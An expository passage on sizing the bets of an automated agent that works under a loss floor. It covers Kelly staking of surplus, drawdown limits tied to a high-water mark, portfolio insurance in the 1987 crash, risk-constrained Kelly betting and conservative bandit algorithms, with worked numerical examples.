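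Nielsen calls the region just above the floor a "dead zone", where the portfolio carries so little risk that it can become virtually stuck. Reducing stakes faster makes the agent reach this zone later but recover more slowly. The Kelly fraction of surplus is the best compromise for an agent with unlimited time and a fixed floor.

A minimum stake can make an agent in the dead zone stop betting altogether. If the smallest available bet is 5, an agent with a surplus of 21.5 can't make the smaller bet it would otherwise choose, so it must stake 23% of its surplus or quit. The owner should decide in advance which it will do, and whether quitting with a few units left counts as failure.

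Some floors reset on a schedule. Nielsen describes hedge fund traders who must stop for the rest of the month after losing 10%, then resume the next month with a new limit measured from their current balance. In Nielsen's model, the best stake depends on both the distance to the floor and the time left before the reset. Far from the reset date, the best stake is the Kelly fraction of surplus. As the date approaches, it rises towards the Kelly fraction of all wealth, unless the fund is right at the floor.

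An agent can't follow this to the end with a bet that settles all at once. At 820 with a floor of 800, the Kelly stake on all wealth is 164, but losing that would take the agent far below the floor, so the rule allows only 20. If this is the last bet before the reset, and the new floor will be a fixed percentage below whatever the agent then has, the best permitted choice is to stake the full 20, because the agent can bet again next month whether it wins or loses. An owner who resets floors monthly should expect a well-designed agent to stake its remaining allowance in the last days of the month if it has good bets to make.

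### When the agent has the odds wrong

All these calculations assume that p is correct. Suppose the agent believes the coin wins 60% of the time but the true figure is 52%. It stakes 20% of its surplus when it should stake 4%. The growth rate of the surplus is

0.52·ln 1.2 + 0.48·ln 0.8 = −0.0123,

so the surplus typically halves every 56 bets. After 200 bets, a surplus of 200 has typically become 17. The floor of 800 holds throughout, and the agent drifts into the dead zone while making bets that are all in its favour. To break even with stakes of 20%, it would have to win about 55% of the time.

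The expected surplus rises by 0.8% with each bet and reaches 984 after 200 bets, because a few very lucky runs pull it up. An owner who tested the agent by averaging its profits over many simulated runs could miss the problem and conclude that the agent was doing well.

The loss has an exact size. Sharma (2026), in *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality*, proved for continuous markets that the growth an investor gives up equals the relative entropy between the true probabilities and those for which the investor's stake would have been right. Relative entropy is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The same relation holds for the coin:

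0.52·ln(0.52/0.60) + 0.48·ln(0.48/0.40) = 0.0131.

In this example, the coin's true probability is 52%, the even-money odds imply 50%, and the agent believes 60%. The best possible growth rate is only 0.0008, which is the relative entropy between the true probability and the one the odds imply. Subtracting 0.0131, the relative entropy between the true probability and the agent's belief, gives the agent's growth rate of −0.0123. Full Kelly staking therefore makes money only if the agent's probabilities are closer to the truth than the bookmaker's. *KellyBench* (2026), a test for AI systems, states the same condition.

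A smaller fraction helps with this in a way that a floor doesn't. If the agent staked a quarter of Kelly, or 5% of its surplus, the surplus would grow slowly at a true win rate of 52%, and at 60% it would grow at 43% of the maximum rate. The one-fifth Kelly agent in the table stakes 4% of its wealth, which is the full Kelly stake for a 52% coin.

Full Kelly can ruin a bettor whose forecasts are less accurate than the bookmaker's. In *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice*, Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues (2021) tested staking methods on about 2,700 Korean horse races, 16,000 basketball games and 32,000 football matches, using forecasts from statistical models. They ran each method 1,000 times on games not used for tuning, shuffling the order and leaving out a tenth of the games each time. They defined ruin as falling below 0.01% of the starting money. In horse racing, where the model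 was slightly more accurate than the public odds, full Kelly ended in ruin in 0.6% of runs. In basketball and football, where the bookmaker was more accurate, it ended in ruin in every run. Fractional Kelly, tuned on separate games, never ended in ruin, and its median run multiplied the starting money by 2.4 in basketball and by 10 in football.

Fractional Kelly still came close to ruin. Its lowest balance in any run was 11% of the starting money when betting on basketball, 3% on football and 0.3% on horse racing. Another method, which limited the estimated chance of falling below a chosen level, fell to 0.9% of its starting money on horse racing. Unlike a floor, this limit depends on forecasts that may be wrong.

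What fraction should an agent use? Hsieh and Barmish note that people often choose it ad hoc. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) derives one from the quality of the estimates. If s² is the variance of the true edges across the bets an agent considers, and τ² is the variance of its estimation errors, the best share of the full Kelly stake is approximately

s²/(s² + τ²).

When the errors are as large as the real differences between bets, the best stake is half of full Kelly, and staking full Kelly gives no expected growth. A statistician would shrink a noisy estimate towards zero by the same ratio. An agent that has already shrunk its estimated edge from 20% to 10% should stake full Kelly on the 10%, because halving the stake again would count the same error twice.

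Practitioners often bet much less, for reasons that no formula includes. Ziemba describes an investment by Mohnish Pabrai that had an estimated 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of total loss. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of wealth, but Pabrai invested 10%.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that fast growth is only one goal among many. Kelly's method maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and someone who values money differently should bet differently. Samuelson accepted that the Kelly bettor will almost certainly be ahead after enough bets, but he denied that this makes the method best for everyone, however long they play, because some people care about how bad the unlikely outcomes are.

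In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson described three investors who each split their money between cash and a stock that is equally likely to quadruple or lose three-quarters of its value. Dick values wealth W at log W and puts half his money in the stock. Harriet is more cautious, valuing wealth at −1/W, and puts in 2/9 of hers. Tom values wealth at √W and puts in everything.

If Harriet copied Dick, she would end each period with either 2.5 or 0.625 times her money. By her own measure, that is worth the same as keeping the money in cash, whereas she values her own choice as much as a guaranteed gain of 11%. After ten periods, her method is worth as much to her as a guaranteed 2.9 times her starting wealth. Dick's is still worth no more to her than cash, although he is likely to be richer.

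Ziemba concedes that Samuelson's points are correct in theory, but argues that Kelly's method is still valuable in practice for people who make many similar bets and understand how widely their wealth can swing. Harry Markowitz, who founded modern portfolio theory, replied that Samuelson is right if the investor values final wealth, but that Kelly's method is the best in the long run if the investor values the growth rate achieved. Markowitz also thought it fair to say that one portfolio "does better in the long run" when it is certain to pull ahead eventually and stay ahead, though that doesn't mean someone with a short life or urgent bills should hold it.

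Another reply comes from Peters (2011), who argues in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* that the logarithm measures how fast a single account grows when its owner reinvests the gains, and so is not a matter of taste. On this view, an average over many imaginary accounts is no use to somebody who has only one. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021) reports an experiment in which people's choices roughly matched the logarithm when gains and losses multiplied their wealth, and moved towards simple expected value when gains and losses were added to it.

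This explains why the logarithm appears so often, but it doesn't answer Harriet, who also has one account and reinvests. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* also considers growth over time, but it proposes dividing the average growth rate by its variability. By that criterion, the best stake on the 60% coin is zero. Few owners would want an agent that turned down such a good bet, but the example shows that caring about the long run isn't enough to determine the stake.

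The objection applies equally to an agent that stakes the Kelly fraction of its surplus. The floor reflects what the owner can't afford to lose, and the logarithm adds a separate assumption about how much the owner values money above that level. An owner who feels as Harriet does about the surplus should have the agent stake about 10% of it on the coin, roughly half Kelly. The case for staking more than the Kelly fraction is weaker. Markowitz argued that doing so adds volatility without adding growth. Tom stakes twice as much as Dick, and his growth rate is exactly zero. By Thorp's theorem, Tom's wealth would swing ever higher and ever lower, although Ziemba writes that he will eventually go bankrupt.

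Kelly limited the claim to games without a fixed end. He wrote that if the betting stops after a set number of rounds, the right stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune. If an owner has written off a surplus of 200 and will close the account after one flip of the 60% coin, they may reasonably want the agent to stake all 200.

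## Raising the floor as wealth grows

A fixed floor protects a smaller share of an agent's money as the agent's wealth grows. Suppose an agent starts with 1,000 and a floor of 800, and grows its money to 5,000. Its surplus is now 4,200, so it stakes 840 on the 60% coin, the Kelly fraction of that surplus. Five losses in a row would bring it down to 2,176. The rule permits this because the agent lost only winnings, but an owner who has come to count on the 5,000 may find the loss unacceptable. The owner can protect part of the gains by raising the floor, which leaves the agent less to bet with.

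### A floor tied to the high-water mark

The best-known method makes the floor a fixed share λ of the high-water mark M, so that F = λM. With λ = 0.8, the agent can never fall more than 20% below its peak. Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, worked out how an investor should behave under this limit, and found that the amount at risk should stay proportional to the surplus W − λM. For a Kelly bettor on an even-money coin, the stake is

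(p − q) × (W − λM).

The table starts from 1,000 with λ = 0.8 and follows the first two bets on the 60% coin.

| Results so far | Wealth | High-water mark | Floor | Surplus | Next stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 40 |
| Win | 1,040 | 1,040 | 832 | 208 | 41.6 |
| Loss | 960 | 1,000 | 800 | 160 | 32 |
| Win, then loss | 998.4 | 1,040 | 832 | 166.4 | 33.3 |
| Loss, then win | 992 | 1,000 | 800 | 192 | 38.4 |

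When the agent wins 40 while its wealth is at its peak, the floor rises by 32 and the surplus by only 8. A loss comes entirely out of the surplus, so the order of wins and losses matters, which it doesn't with a fixed floor. An agent that wins and then loses ends up slightly richer than one that loses and then wins, but it is allowed to risk less.

Grossman and Zhou point out that an investor at an all-time high should expect to hold less in risky assets soon afterwards. With the coin, a stake of 40 at the peak is followed by one of 41.6 with probability 0.6 or 32 with probability 0.4, an average of 37.8. Well below the peak, where a win doesn't raise the floor, the average stake rises by 4% from one bet to the next.

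At the start, this agent is gambling with its capital. Once its wealth reaches 1,250, the floor rises to 1,000, and from then on it can lose only winnings.

Setting λ = 1 would protect every gain, but the agent would never bet. It starts at its high-water mark, so its surplus and stake are both zero, and it can't build a surplus without betting. An owner who wants to protect nearly everything can instead keep the floor a fixed amount below the peak, such as F = M − 200. The agent then stakes 40 at every new peak, whether it has 1,000 or 100,000, and gains about 4 per bet on average, so its earnings don't compound.

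### What the guarantee costs

Kardaras, Obłój and Platen (2012), in *The Numéraire Property and Long-Term Growth Optimality for Drawdown-Constrained Investments*, proved that with continuous trading no strategy that respects the limit can grow faster in the long run than 1 − λ times the Kelly rate. Grossman and Zhou's rule achieves that rate. On the 60% coin, the figures are roughly these:

| λ | Largest fall from peak | First stake from 1,000 | Share of Kelly growth | Bets to double |
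|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 200 | 100% | 34 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100 | 50% | 69 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 40 | 20% | 172 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 20 | 10% | 344 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0% | Never |

(The coin pays out in steps, which makes doubling up to 8% quicker than the continuous formula implies.)

Raising the floor as wealth grows slows growth much more than a fixed floor of 800, which causes a one-off delay of about 80 bets. With λ = 0.8, four-fifths of every new gain leaves the betting pool for good. After 200 typical bets, the agent has roughly 2,500, compared with about 12,000 with the fixed floor and 4,200 if it staked 4% of its wealth every time.

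The agent will also spend a lot of time near its floor. Kardaras and colleagues showed that, with probability 1, wealth under this rule comes arbitrarily close to the floor again and again, and also keeps reaching new peaks. An owner who chooses λ = 0.8 should expect that, in normal operation, the agent will sometimes be almost 20% below its peak and betting tiny amounts in the dead zone.

A compromise is to raise the floor in steps. Suppose the floor stays at 800 until wealth first reaches 2,000, then moves to 1,600 until wealth reaches 4,000, and so on. To double its wealth from 1,000, the agent has to turn a surplus of 200 into 1,200, which takes about 89 typical bets instead of 172. But the floor protects a smaller share of the agent's wealth as the agent nears each step, so just before reaching 2,000 it could still lose 60% of what it has.

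### The same problem with a different utility function

Cherny and Obłój (2013), in *Portfolio optimisation under non-linear drawdown constraints in a semimartingale financial model*, showed that a drawdown limit is not much harder to plan for than ordinary betting, even though it depends on the whole history of an account. An investor with such a limit gets the same long-run growth of expected utility as an investor with no limit and a suitably changed utility function. The result covers floors that rise in steps as well as floors at a fixed share of the peak.

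For the fixed share, the change is simple. Economists measure a person's dislike of risking a given share of their wealth by a number ρ, called relative risk aversion. It is 1 for Samuelson's Dick, who values wealth by its logarithm, 2 for the cautious Harriet and 0.5 for the bold Tom. The limit replaces ρ with

λ + (1 − λ)ρ.

With λ = 0.8, Harriet's 2 becomes 1.2, Tom's 0.5 becomes 0.9, and Dick's stays at 1. With continuous trading and no floor, Harriet would stake half the Kelly fraction of her wealth and Tom would stake twice the Kelly fraction. With the floor, Harriet should stake 83% of the Kelly fraction of her surplus and Tom 111%. An owner who has settled on a high λ can therefore worry much less about which utility function is right, because the floor already provides most of the protection that a cautious attitude would otherwise have to provide.

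The two investors have equal scores, but the one without a limit can still suffer a fall in wealth of any size. Training an agent to have the changed utility function would therefore not reproduce the floor.

The proof also shows how to build the agent, using a simulated account that bets with no floor. When the simulated account reaches a new peak, the real account does too, and its value as a multiple of its starting value is the simulated account's multiple raised to the power 1 − λ. When the simulated account falls below its peak, the real account's percentage drop from its own peak is 1 − λ times as large. With λ = 0.8, a simulated account that has grown 32-fold corresponds to a real account that has doubled. If the simulated account then loses half its value, the real one loses 10%.

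### Separate bets and a known end date

These results assume that the investor can adjust continuously and has unlimited time. Most agents place separate bets, and Klass and Nowicki (2005) showed in *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal* that the rule can then fail to give the fastest long-run growth.

The rule is still safe when the floor rises. Hsieh (2026) proved in *On Control of Drawdown* that a bet is certain to keep an account within its drawdown limit if and only if the worst possible loss plus trading costs does not exceed the surplus. This is the same exposure rule, and it needs no adjustment for the rising floor because a win large enough to raise the floor raises wealth by more.

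Hsieh also calculated what constant fraction of wealth an agent could stake with the same guarantee. To be sure of staying within 20% of its peak over 21 bets on the coin, it could stake at most 1.06% of its wealth each time, or 10.6 from 1,000. Over 100 bets, the limit falls to 0.22%. An agent that sizes its bets by its surplus can start by staking 40 because it cuts its stakes after losses.

A known end date changes the best plan. Hsieh's agent maximises expected final wealth, and the proof that it beats betting a constant fraction has it stake its entire surplus on the last bet. Agarwal and Sircar (2016), in *Portfolio Benchmarking under Drawdown Constraint and Stochastic Sharpe Ratio*, studied an investor who cares about final wealth as a share of its peak. With constant volatility, that investor sells all risky assets when wealth nears its maximum, because a new peak brings no reward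 and a fall counts against them. An owner who grades an agent on how little it has fallen from its peak rewards the same behaviour.

Hsieh tested the method on an American share fund and a government bond fund, using 2,910 daily returns from January 2015 to July 2026. The method had a higher average return than the best constant fraction at every drawdown limit above zero. But the simulations drew their returns from the same days that defined the worst possible loss, so no simulated day could be worse than the method had allowed for.

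### When prices jump or nobody is buying

Markets sometimes fall further in a day than portfolio insurers allowed for. Suppose a fund uses the standard method, constant-proportion portfolio insurance, with 1,000, a floor of 800 and a multiplier of 4. Its surplus is 200, so it holds four times that, 800, in shares. If shares fall by 10%, it loses 80 and its surplus drops to 120, so it should hold only 480 in shares. It has 720, so it must sell a third of them.

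A fall of more than 25% before the fund could sell would break its floor. Cont and Tankov (2009) found in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance in the Presence of Jumps in Asset Prices* that this gap risk grows with the multiplier.

Portfolio insurance faced a major test in October 1987. Jessen, in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance*, describes how funds that year traded between shares and cash, using option theory to put a floor under the portfolio as if they had bought a contract to sell at a fixed price. Because they had no such contract, the floor depended on finding buyers for their shares as the market fell.

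On Monday 19 October, the S&P 500 index fell by about 20%. A constant-proportion fund with a multiplier of 5 that could not trade that day would have lost its whole surplus, and one with a multiplier of 4 would have kept a fifth of it. Funds that could trade risked driving prices down further. Insurers often sold index futures, which are contracts to trade the index at a later date, because this was quicker than selling hundreds of different shares. Heavy selling makes futures cheap compared with the shares. Then, as the conference paper *Observations and inferences about the fixed cost in protective put strategy* explains, arbitrageurs buy the cheap futures and sell shares, which lowers share prices further. The insurers respond to the lower prices by selling again. Economists still dispute how much of the crash the insurers caused, but the plan had a clear weakness, because each fund had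 assumed that it could sell without moving the price, and that assumption fails when many funds follow the same formula.

An agent that keeps its exposure within its surplus has a multiplier of at most 1 and doesn't need to sell in time to protect its floor. It can still fall below its floor if its account overstates its wealth. Suppose an agent has 600 in cash and an asset that last sold for 600. Its recorded wealth is 1,200, so with λ = 0.8 its floor is 960 and its surplus is 240. If the only buyer offers 300 for the asset, the agent has only 900 and is below its floor before it places another bet.

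Bad prices do more harm when the floor can rise, because a brief spike raises the high-water mark permanently. If that asset had traded once at 1,200, the high-water mark would be 1,800 and the floor 1,440, and the agent would have to stop betting because of a gain it never had. It is safer to raise the floor only after the agent has turned a gain into cash.

An agent that pays for its own computing will gradually fall below the floor even if it never bets, so the owner has to pay those costs separately or set money aside for them.

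### Limiting the chance of a fall

An owner who can tolerate a small chance of a large loss can limit the probability of that loss instead. In *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016) look for the bets that grow wealth fastest while keeping the chance that it ever falls below a chosen share of its starting value under a set limit. They use "drawdown" to mean a fall from starting wealth, and their agent stakes a constant fraction of its current wealth.

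Computing that chance exactly is hard, so they replace it with a simpler condition. Let R be the factor by which one round of betting multiplies wealth. If

E[R^(−k)] ≤ 1,

then the chance of ever falling below a share x of starting wealth is less than x^k. The bounds for full and half Kelly on the 60% coin, x and x³, are the cases k = 1 and k = 3.

To keep the chance of falling below 70% of starting wealth under 10%, the owner needs 0.7^k = 0.1, which gives k = 6.46. The same k also limits the chance of every other fall, so the chance of ever losing half the starting wealth is at most 0.5^6.46, or about 1.1%.

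On the 60% coin, the condition allows a stake of 5.4% of wealth, just over a quarter of the Kelly fraction, and wealth grows at 47% of the maximum rate. The bound on the agent's chance of losing half its current wealth stays at 1.1% however rich it becomes. A fixed floor of 700 allows a larger first stake, 60 instead of 54, and rules out any fall below 700. But as an agent with that floor gets richer, its stakes approach the full Kelly fraction of its total wealth, and the bound on its chance of losing half its current wealth rises towards 50%.

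Both agents can fall far below their peaks. The agent that stakes 5.4% of its wealth would be more than 30% below its peak after seven losses in a row, and such a run is certain to happen if it plays for long enough.

With a single bet that either wins or loses, the method reduces to fractional Kelly. With many bets to choose from, it can do better than fractional Kelly because it can change how wealth is divided among the bets as well as the total amount bet. Busseti and colleagues tested this with 19 risky bets and 100 possible outcomes, simulating 10,000 runs of 100 rounds. Full Kelly grew at 0.062 per round but fell below 70% of starting wealth in about 40% of runs. Their method with k = 6.46 grew at 0.043 and fell that far in 7.3% of runs, so the 10% bound was somewhat conservative. When they relaxed k until the simulated risk was about 10%, growth rose to 0.047, compared with about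 0.035 for fractional Kelly at the same risk.

In a second test, where returns could take any positive value, fractional Kelly did essentially as well, so the advantage depends on which bets are available. Long (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly for Mutually Exclusive Outcomes*, studied a common case in which only one outcome can win, as in a horse race, and the bookmaker's prices include a margin. Long proved that the constraint changes how much an agent stakes but, under a standard condition, not which outcomes it backs.

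The guarantee is only as good as the agent's probabilities, as Uhrín and colleagues' horse-racing results show.

### Floors that reset

Floors that reset every month, like those of the hedge fund traders Nielsen describes, can tighten in stages. In one example, a trader may run positions that should lose more than 3% on only one day in 20. If the trader loses 5% in a month, the 3% threshold drops to 1%, and if the loss reaches 10%, trading stops.

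A reset gets the agent out of the dead zone, but losses can add up across resets, as they can under any loss limit that renews. An agent that may lose 10% of each month's opening balance can fall from 1,000 to 282 in a year.

An agent with a good bet just before a reset should stake whatever remains of its allowance, because the result hardly affects the next allowance. Suppose the agent started the month with 1,000, so its floor is 900, and it has 905 left with one bet to go. Losing the 5 would reduce next month's allowance only from 90.5 to 90.

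The danger comes when the agent also has a monthly target. If it earns a reward for finishing at 910, it will stake the 5 on a coin that wins only 45% of the time, because refusing the bet guarantees that it misses the target. Nielsen gives the general solution for an investor who wants only to maximise the chance of reaching a target by a deadline, and in it the stakes grow without limit as the deadline approaches. A floor limits the loss each month, but the agent can make the same bet the next month with a new allowance.

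The owner can remove this incentive by letting the monthly review raise the floor but never lower it. The floor is then 90% of the highest month-end balance so far. The agent with 905 would keep its floor of 900. If it lost the last 5, it would have nothing to bet with next month and would stay stopped until the owner decided otherwise. This is inconvenient, but it gives the owner a reason to look at what went wrong.

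Yang and Zhong (2013), in *Towards optimal portfolio strategy to control maximum drawdown*, propose measuring drawdown from the highest point in a rolling window, so that old peaks eventually stop counting. This lets a stopped agent start again without a general reset, but it still gives the agent a reason to wait for an old peak to leave the window. If a peak of 1,000 drops out and the next highest is 920, a floor set at 90% of the peak falls from 900 to 828.

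People can also escape a high-water mark by opening a new fund or account. Hedge funds usually earn performance fees only on profits above their previous peak, so a fund far below its peak may earn none for years. Nielsen notes that, more than once, a fund has closed after a steep fall and its managers have opened a new one. An agent that can open a new account after a loss can do the same, because the new account's high-water mark starts at the lower balance.

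## Trying options whose payoffs are unknown

An agent that has the odds wrong can steadily lose money on bets that all look good, so it needs to learn the odds, often by trying the options. An agent that chooses among suppliers or advertisements sees how its own choice turned out, but not what the others would have paid. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In each round, the agent picks one of several options and receives a payoff that varies around an unknown average. Trying a poor option costs money, but an agent that stops experimenting too early may settle permanently on a mediocre one. An agent's regret is the total payoff it can expect to lose by not always choosing the option with the highest average. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

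Standard bandit algorithms experiment heavily at the start, when they know least. The conservative bandits of Wu and colleagues add a floor to prevent large early losses. One of the options is a baseline with a known average payoff μ₀. After every round t, the agent's total reward must be at least

(1 − α) · μ₀ · t,

where α is the share of the baseline's earnings that the owner is willing to give up.

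### Banking a surplus from the baseline

Wu and colleagues call the agent's margin above this limit its budget:

Z = total reward so far − (1 − α) · μ₀ · t.

The surplus is W − F, where W is the agent's wealth and F is the floor. Wealth is the total reward so far, and the floor rises by (1 − α)μ₀ every round, whatever the agent does.

Suppose the baseline yields 0.5 per round and α is 0.1, so the floor rises by 0.45 each round. Each baseline round adds 0.05 to the surplus. Trying an option that might yield nothing could reduce the surplus by 0.45, so the agent needs nine baseline rounds before one trial. It then has 4.5, and if the tenth round yields nothing, it still has exactly the 4.5 it needs. If the trial yields 1, the surplus rises from 0.45 to 1, which is enough for two more trials.

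The agent needs (1 − α)/α baseline rounds for each trial that might earn nothing. That is 9 rounds when α is 10%, 19 when it is 5%, and 99 when it is 1%. When α is zero, baseline rounds build up no surplus, so the agent can never try anything else.

A seed allowance would get such an agent started. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, adds one to the constraint as a reserve that the owner sets in advance. But a fixed reserve can't fully replace a positive α. With α at zero, a reserve of 5 covers only ten trials that pay nothing. If a good option has an unlucky start, the agent may have to abandon it for good. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) cites a general result of this kind. If an algorithm sees only the payoffs of its own choices and never falls more than a constant amount behind a fixed baseline, then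 in the worst case its regret against some other option grows in proportion to the number of rounds. (*Prudent-Banker* (2026) gets around this with a baseline that mixes over all the options.)

A positive α also has a drawback, because unused surplus accumulates. After 10,000 baseline rounds the agent has a surplus of 500, and the constraint would let it choose a worthless option 1,111 times in a row. An owner who finds that unacceptable also needs a limit on drawdown.

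Some papers, including *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), use a stricter, stage-wise constraint. Every choice must have an expected payoff of at least 1 − α times the baseline's, so the agent can't use an earlier surplus to offset a lower expected payoff. In the example, it could never choose an option that averages less than 0.45, however much it had earned. This constraint could suit a decision that the agent can change in small steps, such as a price, but it doesn't suit a choice among unrelated suppliers, where the agent can infer little about one from what it knows about another.

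### Saving first or exploring along the way

The simplest way to satisfy Wu and colleagues' constraint is to build a surplus before exploring, a method they call BudgetFirst. The agent plays the baseline until its surplus covers the most that an ordinary bandit algorithm is likely to lose, then runs that algorithm freely. If the ordinary algorithm might fall 300 behind over the whole run, the agent needs 6,000 rounds to save 300 at 0.05 a round. If the best option yields 0.6 a round, the agent misses out on 600 in rewards during those rounds, twice the loss the surplus was meant to cover.

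Their better method, Conservative UCB, starts exploring as soon as it can afford to. It builds on a standard algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". Each round has four steps:

1. For every option, compute the average payoff so far and a margin of error, which give an upper and a lower bound. The margins are wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every true average stays within its bounds throughout.
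2. Take the option with the highest upper bound as the candidate.
3. Estimate what the surplus would be after trying the candidate. Value the candidate and every past trial at the current lower bound for that option, and value past baseline rounds at μ₀.
4. If the estimate is zero or more, try the candidate. Otherwise play the baseline, which adds αμ₀ to the surplus.

The algorithm is optimistic when choosing what to try, which gives rarely tried options a chance because their upper bounds are high. It estimates its surplus pessimistically because it doesn't know the true averages, and an optimistic estimate could lead it to risk surplus it doesn't have. As long as the true averages lie within their bounds, the real surplus is at least as large as the estimate.

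This pessimism can be severe. In the simplest version, the margin after s trials of an option is √(2·ln(Ks³/δ)/s), where K is the number of options besides the baseline. With four such options and a δ of 1 in 10,000, an option that really averages 0.6 has a lower bound of zero until the agent has tried it about 140 times. Until then, the agent has to budget for it as if it were worthless. The lower bound doesn't reach 0.45 until about 3,100 trials. Before that point, the agent counts the option as reducing the surplus, although each trial adds 0.15 on average. Wu and colleagues also give a more complicated margin that works better in practice.

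Even so, Conservative UCB has a much better guarantee than BudgetFirst. Over n rounds, its regret is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows only logarithmically with n. Ordinary UCB has the first term alone, so safety adds a separate cost. BudgetFirst instead multiplies the ordinary regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. If the run becomes a hundred times longer, the ordinary regret grows about tenfold, and so does what BudgetFirst pays for safety. The amount that Conservative UCB pays hardly changes.

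The added loss is smaller still when the baseline is nearly as good as the best option and the others are clearly worse, because the agent discards the bad options quickly and loses little while it plays the baseline.

No algorithm can avoid the added regret altogether. Wu and colleagues proved that any algorithm that keeps to the constraint on average has, for some set of payoffs, expected regret at least proportional to the larger of √(Kn) and K/(αμ₀). Conservative UCB is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible in the worst case. The bound holds even if the agent has to meet the constraint only in the last round.

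In practice, though, checking the constraint only at the end lowers regret a lot. Wu and colleagues simulated a baseline paying 0.5 on average, one better option at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4, averaging about 4,000 runs for each result. With α at 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB. Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm that has to meet the constraint only at the end, had very low regret, but it broke the constraint in the first rounds by exploring early.

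If the owner does not know the baseline's exact payoff, the agent can estimate it like any other option and use the upper bound of its estimate to calculate what the baseline would have earned. This made little difference in the simulations, and the regret guarantee stays of the same order.

### Expected rewards and money received

Conservative UCB guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the expected payoffs of the options it chooses add up to the required total, but the money the agent receives may still fall short.

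Suppose the agent has played the baseline nine times and received 4.5. It also knows for certain that another option pays 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.6. The algorithm lets it play that option without limit, because each play raises the expected surplus. But the next two plays have a 16% chance of both paying nothing, which would leave the agent with 4.5 after eleven rounds, below the floor of 4.95. The guarantee covers only expected payoffs, so it doesn't help an owner who has to pay a bill from this account.

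Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, give a method that protects the money itself. Before each trial, the method adds up what the agent has actually received and assumes that the trial will pay nothing. If the total would still be at or above the floor, the agent may play whatever option an ordinary bandit algorithm recommends. Otherwise it plays the baseline. In the example, the method would allow the first play after nine baseline rounds, but not the second if the first paid nothing.

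This is the exposure rule applied to one trial at a time, and it holds with certainty. It requires a baseline whose payoff is known, or at least within known limits above zero, and it assumes that payoffs are never negative. If a trial could cost the agent 2, for example through a penalty clause, the agent would need a surplus of 2.45, or 49 baseline rounds.

Du and colleagues' method gives a stronger guarantee than Conservative UCB, yet in simulations it played the baseline less often and had significantly lower regret. The simulations used up to 144 options, with a baseline paying 0.7 and the others averaging between 0.2 and 0.8. Conservative UCB is more cautious because it relies on a very low estimate of the expected value of the agent's past choices, whereas Du and colleagues' method uses the exact total the agent has received. In theory, the constraint adds a constant amount of regret,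 however long the agent plays.

### Making the accounts less pessimistic

A lot of later work has tried to reduce the time that agents spend on the baseline. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) tested a version of Conservative UCB that was given the true surplus. Its regret was almost the same as ordinary UCB's. So in that simulation, nearly all the extra regret came from underestimating the surplus rather than from the constraint itself.

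They propose valuing past trials at what the agent actually received, minus a single allowance for luck. This allowance is usually smaller than the total of separate margins for each option, because good and bad luck on different trials partly cancel out. They also let the agent consider every option that passes the test, whereas Conservative UCB returns to the baseline if its top choice fails, even when another promising option would pass.

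Garcelon and colleagues also suggest checking the constraint only at set intervals, as a manager might do every few days. With a check every 100 rounds, the agent in the example could start with ten trials that pay nothing, then play the baseline 90 times and end with exactly the required 45. Regret falls as checks become rarer, but the agent has earned nothing after the first ten rounds. An owner should allow this only if a shortfall between checks is acceptable.

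Cheng deals with two further kinds of excess caution, which arise when the agent doesn't know the baseline's average. Suppose a candidate is identical to the baseline, and the agent knows only that both average between 0.4 and 0.6. A test that treats them separately compares the candidate's worst case, 0.4, with 0.54, which is 90% of the baseline's best case. It records a possible loss of 0.14, although the two options can't differ. Cheng's method estimates the difference directly and records a gain of at least 0.04.

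The other problem is that early estimates may never be updated. If the agent valued a trial at almost nothing because it knew little at the time, that low value still reduces its recorded winnings after it has learned that the option is good. Cheng recalculates the value of all past choices with the latest information, as Conservative UCB does, and keeps the earlier figure if it was higher.

In simulations with 200 rounds and an α of 5%, agents that began with 20 varied past observations played the baseline in 88.2% of rounds under the separate test, 19.4% when they estimated the difference directly, and 0.5% when they also revalued past choices. With revaluation they earned 6.1% more than the baseline, almost as much as an algorithm with no safety test. When the past observations came only from the baseline, estimating the difference directly hardly helped, and agents still played the baseline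 in 91.8% of rounds. Revaluing past choices cut this to 12.1%. The simulated payoffs followed the kind of model the method assumes and didn't change over time, so the gains could be smaller in a real market. Like Conservative UCB, the method protects only expected rewards.

An agent can also learn from people's preferences, as when developers show users two answers from a language model and ask which is better. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows that the usual safety test can fail badly with this kind of feedback. A comparison reveals only how much better one answer is than another, so the agent may never learn how good its answers are in absolute terms. Its pessimistic estimate of the surplus can then stay low forever, so the agent keeps choosing the baseline and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

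Their solution is to score each answer by its chance of beating the best one available, which depends only on differences between answers. When exploring could break the constraint, the agent shows the baseline next to the answer it can learn most from, since comparing the baseline with itself would teach it nothing. The constraint counts only the better answer of each pair, so any pair that includes the baseline satisfies it. In simulations, their algorithms met the constraint in every round, while versions without the constraint broke it early on in nearly all settings. The user may still see one bad answer, so this wouldn't work for an agent that bears the losses from both options.

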